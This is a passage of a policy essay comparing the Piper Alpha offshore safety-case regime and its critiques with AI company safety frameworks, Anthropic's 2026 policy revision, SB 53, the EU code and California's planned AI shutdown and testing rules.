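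The terms "internal governance practices" and "healthy risk culture" are at least as vague as the civil rights laws were. If a regulator accepted a safety committee's existence as proof of compliance, companies would probably set up many committees. The regulator would learn more by asking for the last ten decisions each committee changed. The diversity study also gives some support to the EU code's emphasis on naming who is responsible, although hiring managers is a very different task from testing AI models.

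### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump and fitted a temporary cover. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fire that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. Managers on two linked platforms continued production after the first explosion, partly because they were reluctant to shut down without approval from shore, and this helped feed the fire.

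The night shift should have learned about the valve from the platform's written work permits, but staff had been using the permit system carelessly. A government inspector had visited the month before and missed the problem. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that such inspections were too superficial to test whether a platform was safe. He also thought detailed rules about equipment had encouraged companies to comply with the rules instead of thinking about the dangers in their own operations.

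Britain adopted Cullen's main recommendation in 1992. The operator of an offshore platform now has to write a safety case, which identifies everything that could cause a major accident, shows that the company has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and explains how its management will keep them under control. The operator cannot run the platform until the regulator accepts the case. On Cullen's recommendation, responsibility for offshore safety also moved from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no such role.

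No accident on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because such accidents were always rare. If one happened every 25 years on average, there would still be about a 26% chance of going 34 years without one. Companies also redesigned platforms over the same period.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose task is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and may stop looking for ways it could fail. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in his 2009 review that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE Systems,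 which did much of the work, had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified without making this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases often became "shelf-ware" and wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger.

Supporters can reply that the Nimrod case failed because nobody independent examined it properly. In the North Sea, the offshore regulator can reject a safety case, so companies have reason to expect hard questions. Google DeepMind's safety cases go only to an internal council. An AI law that required safety cases but let companies approve their own would copy the North Sea's paperwork without a regulator who can reject it.

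### Anthropic rewrites its safety policy

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. On 24 February 2026 the company published a third version without that promise. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic also committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

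The promise to pause already had an exception in the previous version, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. Under the new version, according to TIME, the company would consider a delay if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's rules let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Co-founders held both posts, so two people with large stakes in the company were responsible for proposing the change. The trustees had to be consulted but could not veto it. They could also have influenced the policy through the directors they chose, since the trust gained its board majority that same month.

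Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would be unable to do safety research on the best models. It also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. One company might be unable to put some of the old policy's safeguards in place without government help, such as security against hackers working for the most capable governments. Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage governments to pass similar rules, but the US government had turned against regulation.

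Chris Painter, METR's policy director, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The organisers of the November 2026 statement against Anthropic objected too. Competition was predictable in 2023, and a promise that a company drops once rivals make it hard to keep protects the public only until then.

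Anthropic could answer that it changed the policy openly, and that keeping a promise it no longer thought wise would have tempted staff to interpret test results so that the pause never applied. The new reports have also exposed the company to criticism, such as METR's review of the August report, but criticism doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Anthropic had also put its SB 53 commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. OpenAI also has a separate framework for legal purposes. This separation may let a company keep its most ambitious promises in a document that is harder for the state to enforce, although SB 53 still forbids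 materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

The EU code is somewhat stricter. Signatories must keep their framework at least "state-of-the-art" and explain each change to it. But the code defines best practice as the methods developers accept as best, so if they all dropped a safeguard together, it might no longer count as best practice.

In the North Sea, an operator needs the regulator's acceptance before making a major change to its safety case. An AI law could require the same for any change that weakens a framework. A milder rule could require 60 days' public notice, which would give trustees, employees and officials time to object. Either rule would have to let companies strengthen their safeguards immediately, and it might still discourage them from promising much in the first place.

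California may soon rely less on companies' own promises. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to plan new AI safety rules, reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

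On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for these laws before they passed. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that the decision whether to call a special session of the legislature to pass them quickly will more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Even with such a law, if a shutdown order arrived on a Saturday night, the company would need someone on duty who knew how to carry it out and didn't have to ask permission first.
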